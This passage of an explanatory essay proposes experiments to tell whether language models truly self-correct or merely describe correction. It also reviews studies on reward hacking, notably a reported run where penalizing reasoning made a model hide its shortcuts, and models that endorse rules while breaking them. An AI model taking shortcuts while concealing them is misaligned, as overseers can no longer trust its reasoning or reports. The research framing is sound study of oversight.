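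Baines and colleagues also tested whether models follow rules they have only read about. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the seven rules but not the other two. The largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of dispatchers following these two rules with descriptions of the same length. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons improve on bare examples, but the result from Baines and colleagues suggests that descriptions without examples are weaker still. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's best training sets contained both reasons and examples.

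Reinforcement learning produced the clearest mismatch between what models wrote and what they did. Some models that had read the charter used its ideas in their written reasoning, occasionally quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar split between what a model says and how it behaves. When a model learns to cheat on programming tests, its behavior can get worse in general, but telling it during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent that. The researchers tried to get the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model defended this view, even in debates. Yet when it learned to cheat, its behavior elsewhere deteriorated more than that of a model that hadn't read the documents. Documents did steer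 later behavior when they linked cheating to something new, so reading may be better at adding associations than at overturning old ones.

### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

A model's words can also improve without its behavior improving. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without properly doing the task, as Ana would if she copied from the answer sheet.

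According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made it mention them less. The passage doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts.

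If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it used the language of cheating would have thought it was becoming more honest.

Baines's models kept endorsing a rule after they had stopped following it, and Google's model stopped mentioning shortcuts but kept taking them. What a model says about a norm can therefore differ from what it does. To find out whether a norm governs a model, researchers have to watch what it does when it would benefit from breaking the norm. They need causal tests to find out whether its written reasoning affects those choices.

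Google's result is weak evidence about tutoring text, because the model wasn't learning from a record of anyone being guided. Reinforcement learning penalized the model's own words, which trained it to leave some of them out. Pretraining has no such penalty, and it makes a pupil's confession more probable whenever the transcript contains one. For a fair test, researchers would pretrain otherwise identical models, some on transcripts in which tutors help pupils resist temptation and others on transcripts about something else. They would then give the models tasks with an easy way to cheat and count how often they cheated, regardless of what they wrote about cheating.

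## Tests that could separate regulation from description

Researchers can test for self-correction, as they can for cheating, by counting what a model does, whatever it writes about it. A describing model, which has learned only how self-correction looks in text, might write "too big, the ten goes over" under a sum. So might a self-regulating model, which monitors its own work and changes it when it goes wrong. Researchers could use five kinds of test to tell the two apart, though any single test can mislead.

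### Taking away every cue

The experimenter gives the model a list of sums and removes anything that might prompt it to check, including phrases such as "wait" and "be careful" and less obvious cues such as a second turn for revisions. A model that only describes self-regulation will either stop checking or write checks as often after right answers as after wrong ones, so D, the rate at which it changes wrong answers minus the rate at which it changes right ones, will be near zero. A self-regulating model will still change wrong answers more often than right ones.

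Differences in difficulty can produce a false positive. Suppose a model does 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones, and gets 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones wrong. It then changes half of its answers to the hard sums at random and leaves the easy ones alone. It will change about 40 of its 100 wrong answers and 10 of its 100 right ones, so D will be 0.30, although the model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers can rule this out by having the model do each sum many times and comparing its right and wrong attempts at the same sum.

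The test can also miss self-regulation. If a model corrects its mistakes before it writes anything, or makes no mistakes, its output contains no corrections for researchers to measure.

### Moving the error to another speaker

Tsui's comparison puts the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. A model that only describes regulation and has learned the tutor's part will correct the user's message but not its own reply, while a self-regulating model will correct both about equally often. The chat models Tsui tested also had a large blind spot outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% on problems about logic and tracking objects.

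In that comparison, the error's position changes along with the speaker. To separate the effects of position and speaker, researchers could put the error in an earlier, finished turn, sometimes the user's and sometimes the model's, and then have the user ask the model to double the result. Half the items should contain no error, or a model that objects to everything will pass.

Counting words such as "Wait" and "But" would be a misleading test. In the word problems, Tsui found 179.5% more of them in responses to users' errors than in responses to the model's own. Part of that difference may be conversational habit, since "But" is a natural way to start disagreeing with someone else.

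### Natural mistakes in unfamiliar fields

A model might pass both tests on school arithmetic because its training text contains so many examples of pupils making and correcting the same slips. A harder test uses the model's own mistakes in a field that no tutoring transcript covers. Researchers could invent a country with a nine-day week and ask which day comes 100 days after the third day of the week. A model that only describes self-regulation would have no familiar slip and correction to reproduce, so its checks should no longer be related to its mistakes. A self-regulating model could still check its answer by counting back, or by noticing that 99 days is exactly 11 weeks.

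The model might also fail because it doesn't understand the nine-day week. Tsui inserted errors because natural mistakes make it hard to tell a model that can't recognize its error from one that doesn't check for one. Researchers can put all the rules in the prompt and keep only the mistakes that the model corrects once someone points them out. This slightly overstates the model's ability because it excludes the hardest mistakes. Success can also mislead if the problem is only familiar arithmetic under unfamiliar names.

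### Deleting the second thoughts

Ana's muttering may have helped her find the mistake, or she may already have found it when she spoke. Researchers can investigate the same question in a model by editing its text. They stop the model after it writes the words that identify a mistake but before it gives a new answer. They then delete those words, or replace them with a passage of the same length from another problem or with filler such as a row of dots, and make the model answer immediately.

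The describing model's answer should stay the same in every version. If the self-regulating model was using the words, it should return to 713 more often without them. If it does as well with dots, it needed the extra computation but not the words. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model is only describing, because it may have detected the mistake internally and then reported it. Ryle's skilled performer, who checks without a separate act of thinking, would fail this test.

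Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked a related question without editing anything. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models, some of which could also process images, on six sets of problems. GPT-4o marked each response for nine behaviors. For each behavior b, the researchers calculated

Lift(b) = P(right answer | b present) − P(right answer | b absent).

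The table shows how often four of the behaviors appeared across the sets of problems, and their Lift in text-only models. The last column compares responses to the same problem from one small reasoning model, which answered each of 250 problems eight times.

| Behavior | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift (points) | Same problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
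| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | about the same | about the same | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models express doubt far more often than other models, but doubt doesn't predict right answers. Well-matched confidence predicts them best and is no more common in reasoning models. Its link to right answers may be inflated, because GPT-4o had the correct answers when it marked the responses and could therefore label a confident wrong answer overconfident.

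The results for self-correction are better than the paper's title suggests. Its Lift doubles in comparisons of responses to the same problem, probably because models correct themselves most on hard problems. Among responses with at least one reasoning failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. But in one family of models that process images, its Lift fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the largest reasoning model corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses.

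Lift also measures something different from D. Ben changed 60 of his 100 wrong answers and 2 of his 100 right ones, so his D is 0.58 however good his changes are. Suppose both changes to right answers make them wrong. If all 60 changes to wrong answers make them right, his Lift is +26 points, but if only 30 do, it is −23. A pupil who is good at noticing mistakes but poor at fixing them can therefore have a negative Lift. Nyandwi and colleagues also stress that Lift doesn't show what caused the right answers, so it can't replace the editing test.

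Other recent work suggests that much written reflection is superficial. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tracked words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" in the text of student models while a teacher model scored it. The students used these words more and more often, eventually exceeding the teacher's rate, though the count also included "but", "no" and "well", which have many other uses. Zhu and colleagues suppressed reflection by altering models' internal states. This shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy, so much of the deleted reflection evidently wasn't needed for the answers.

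### Altering the internal state

For the last test, researchers look for an internal state that differs after right and wrong steps, and then change it. Weakening this state should stop a self-regulating model from correcting its mistakes but leave its ordinary arithmetic intact. Adding it after a right step should make the model search for a mistake that isn't there. If a model only describes self-regulation, the same changes should affect at most how often it writes "wait".

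Existing experiments come close to this. Zhu and colleagues altered a state linked to reflection, and Tsui altered one linked to the speaker. Ye and colleagues had a probe for mistakes but used it only to delete sentences.

A strong push can simply disrupt the model. At Tsui's strongest setting, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the very easy questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, even a random push of the same size raised the score on these questions. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths and compare the results with those of random pushes. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

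### Four sets of training text

A model that passes all five tests may still have learned to regulate itself from something other than tutoring. To find out, researchers would have to control its training text. They could start with a base model whose text contained as little tutoring, corrected homework and debugging talk as possible. It would need some pretraining first, because an untrained model can't attempt a sum. They would then continue pretraining four copies for an equal number of tokens, all on the same problems:

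1. Explanations: the copy reads worked solutions without pupils or mistakes.
2. Transcripts: it reads real tutoring sessions.
3. Shuffled transcripts: it reads the same sessions with the tutors' replies exchanged, so that Ana's 715 might get a reply meant for a pupil who misread a digit.
4. Own attempts: it tries each problem itself, a tutor responds to what it wrote, and it trains on the resulting text.

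Comparing the transcripts with the explanations shows whether the dialogues teach anything that good mathematical prose doesn't. Comparing them with the shuffled version shows whether the tutor's help has to fit the pupil's mistake. Comparing them with the copy's own attempts shows what a model gains from being tutored rather than reading someone else's tutoring.

Shuffling the tutor's replies at random would put "well done" under some wrong answers and teach bad arithmetic. The shuffle should therefore swap replies to wrong answers only with each other, preferably within the same problem. The tutor would then still object when the student is wrong, but the objection wouldn't match the mistake. The explanations also need as much mathematical detail as the dialogues, or the experiment will have the same problem as Akter and colleagues' comparison.

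Feedback during pretraining is feasible. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes pretraining that uses the model's own continuations. When the number of continuations rose from two to 16, two of the three overall scores improved substantially and the third barely changed.

### The kittens and the yoke

The own-attempts copy will make different mistakes from the pupils, so its tutor will say different things even if researchers keep the problems, the number of replies and the level of help the same. Richard Held and Alan Hein dealt with a similar difficulty in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried another around. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. After eight weeks, the walkers avoided an apparent drop and the passengers did not. Psychologists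 call the passenger a yoked control, because it receives what its partner's actions produce.

Later researchers had trouble repeating the result. In a 1988 version, kittens that couldn't walk still learned to judge depth if they had toy cars to watch, so the passengers in the original experiment may have failed to learn from inattention rather than lack of movement. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that recorded data for robots can include the operator's commands, whereas the passenger kitten had no access to the walking kitten's. A tutoring transcript likewise records the pupil's attempts, so its reader gets more information than the passenger did.

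Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of game-playing agents. The active agent played, and both agents learned from the record of its games, in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents preferred different moves after training in more than 75% of situations on average. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent made more random moves, which added more poor moves and their consequences to the record. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes the active agent's advantage as a form of self-correction, since it discovers its mistakes through its own play.

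A yoked test of language models should start with the copy that makes its own attempts. Researchers would record its attempts and the tutor's replies, then train a second model on the same text in the same order. The second model has to come from a separate pretraining run, much as Ostrovski's passive agents started with different random weights from their partners. If both models started with the same weights, learning to predict the same tokens in the same order would keep them identical, whichever of them wrote the text. If the only training is next-token prediction, being tutored can help a model only by supplying text that suits its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning is different because the reward can depend on what the model has just done.

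*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) tested whether it matters that a model's rewards depend on its own answers. Some copies of a language model earned rewards in a two-turn game by producing a particular pair of answers. Each had a yoked twin that received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers later learned a new task faster, while the yoked copies learned it at about the same speed as copies that had received no reward. The experiment shows that yoked designs are practical with language models, but its rewards contained no explanations and it didn't measure self-correction.

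Without a yoked control, an effect of the data's quality can be mistaken for an effect of its source. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on preferences between another model's outputs instead of its own. The gains became small or disappeared, and the researchers concluded that the source of the data mattered, not its quality. But the other model had only 3 billion parameters, so its outputs may have been worse.

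*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared a small model's own recoveries with corrections written using extra information. It matched the two more closely, using the same faulty beginnings and continuations of the same length. Training on the model's own recoveries gave 87.5% accuracy on the test of these continuations, compared with 85.2% for training on the supplied corrections.

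### What each hypothesis predicts

The figures in this table are invented. They show the pattern of D that each hypothesis predicts when the four copies solve new problems without cues.

| Hypothesis | Explanations | Transcripts | Shuffled transcripts | Own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good mathematical text is enough | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Seeing mistakes and objections is enough | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
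| Reading help that fits the mistake is enough | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reading helps, but feedback on one's own work adds more | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Reading teaches only description | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Researchers should also have each copy play the tutor and correct a pupil. If reading teaches only description, the transcript copy should correct the pupil well and still have a low D when it works alone. Suppose the own-attempts copy does best overall. If the separately trained reader of its record does equally well, the advantage came from the text. If the reader does worse, the text probably helped because it suited the mistakes of the model that wrote it.

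The expected differences are small but measurable. If a copy changed 10% of 1,000 wrong answers and 5% of 1,000 right ones, the margin of error on its D of 0.05 would be about 0.02. Chance differences between training runs could be larger, so researchers would need several runs for each set of text. If every copy scored near zero, the models might be too weak, and researchers could conclude little about tutoring.

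### Tracing a correction to its sources

Pretraining many models is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to trace one model's behavior back to its training documents. Ideally they would remove a document, train the model again and see what changed. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

I(z, q) = g_q · H⁻¹g_z.

Here g_z describes how small changes to the weights affect the model's error on document z, g_q does the same for an answer q, and H adjusts for how these effects vary as the weights change. A high score means training on z tends to make q more probable.

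In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical problems, the answer almost never appeared there, but the influential documents often showed how to carry out the procedure. The formula for the slope of a line, for example, appeared in code and in textbook-style explanations. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers.

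So reading can apparently teach a model a procedure that it uses on new problems, which supports the case for tutoring transcripts. But a model that has learned to find slopes has not necessarily learned to notice when a slope is wrong. Researchers could apply the same method to instances where a model catches its own mistakes. If the same documents influenced corrections of many different mistakes, that would suggest a general habit of checking. Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's questions, would be worth searching because it supplied about ten times its expected share of the documents most influential for the mathematical problems.

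Ruis and colleagues covered only a sample of the pretraining text and ignored fine-tuning, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores themselves by retraining small models without the relevant text. The method usually gave higher scores to relevant text on average, but its top ten documents often contained only indirect evidence, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For facts about two things, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top documents in one test mentioned only one of them. A search for the sources of "Wait, that's too big" might similarly find pages that share the phrase but contain no checking.

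Changing the training text is a stronger test, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of such changes. Whole documents may also be too coarse a unit. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe trying to make a small model less toxic. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxic output by no more than 10%, while suppressing about 2% of tokens reduced it by a factor of four to ten. For a tutoring transcript, researchers would probably have to score each turn separately.

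Matlin and colleagues also warn that a finished model retains little record of how it developed. Text that helped form an ability can become redundant once the model has it. If tutoring transcripts started a habit of checking and later text strengthened it, a search based on the final weights could miss the transcripts' role. To detect that role, researchers would need checkpoints from throughout training.

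### Why commercial models can't settle it

Outsiders can't do this with finished commercial models, because they don't have the training text, the checkpoints, or copies trained without tutoring transcripts. Developers have usually rewarded these models for right answers on their own attempts, and the pretraining text may include other models' reasoning. Some of the simpler tests are also hard to run, since many companies don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply, as Tsui's comparison requires.

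Such a model could pass the tests that outsiders can run. Passing would be good evidence of self-regulation, but it would show little about where the ability came from. Post-training can change visible behavior very quickly. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo-3 that were fine-tuned from the same base model on different examples, before any reinforcement learning. The version trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary assistant answers.
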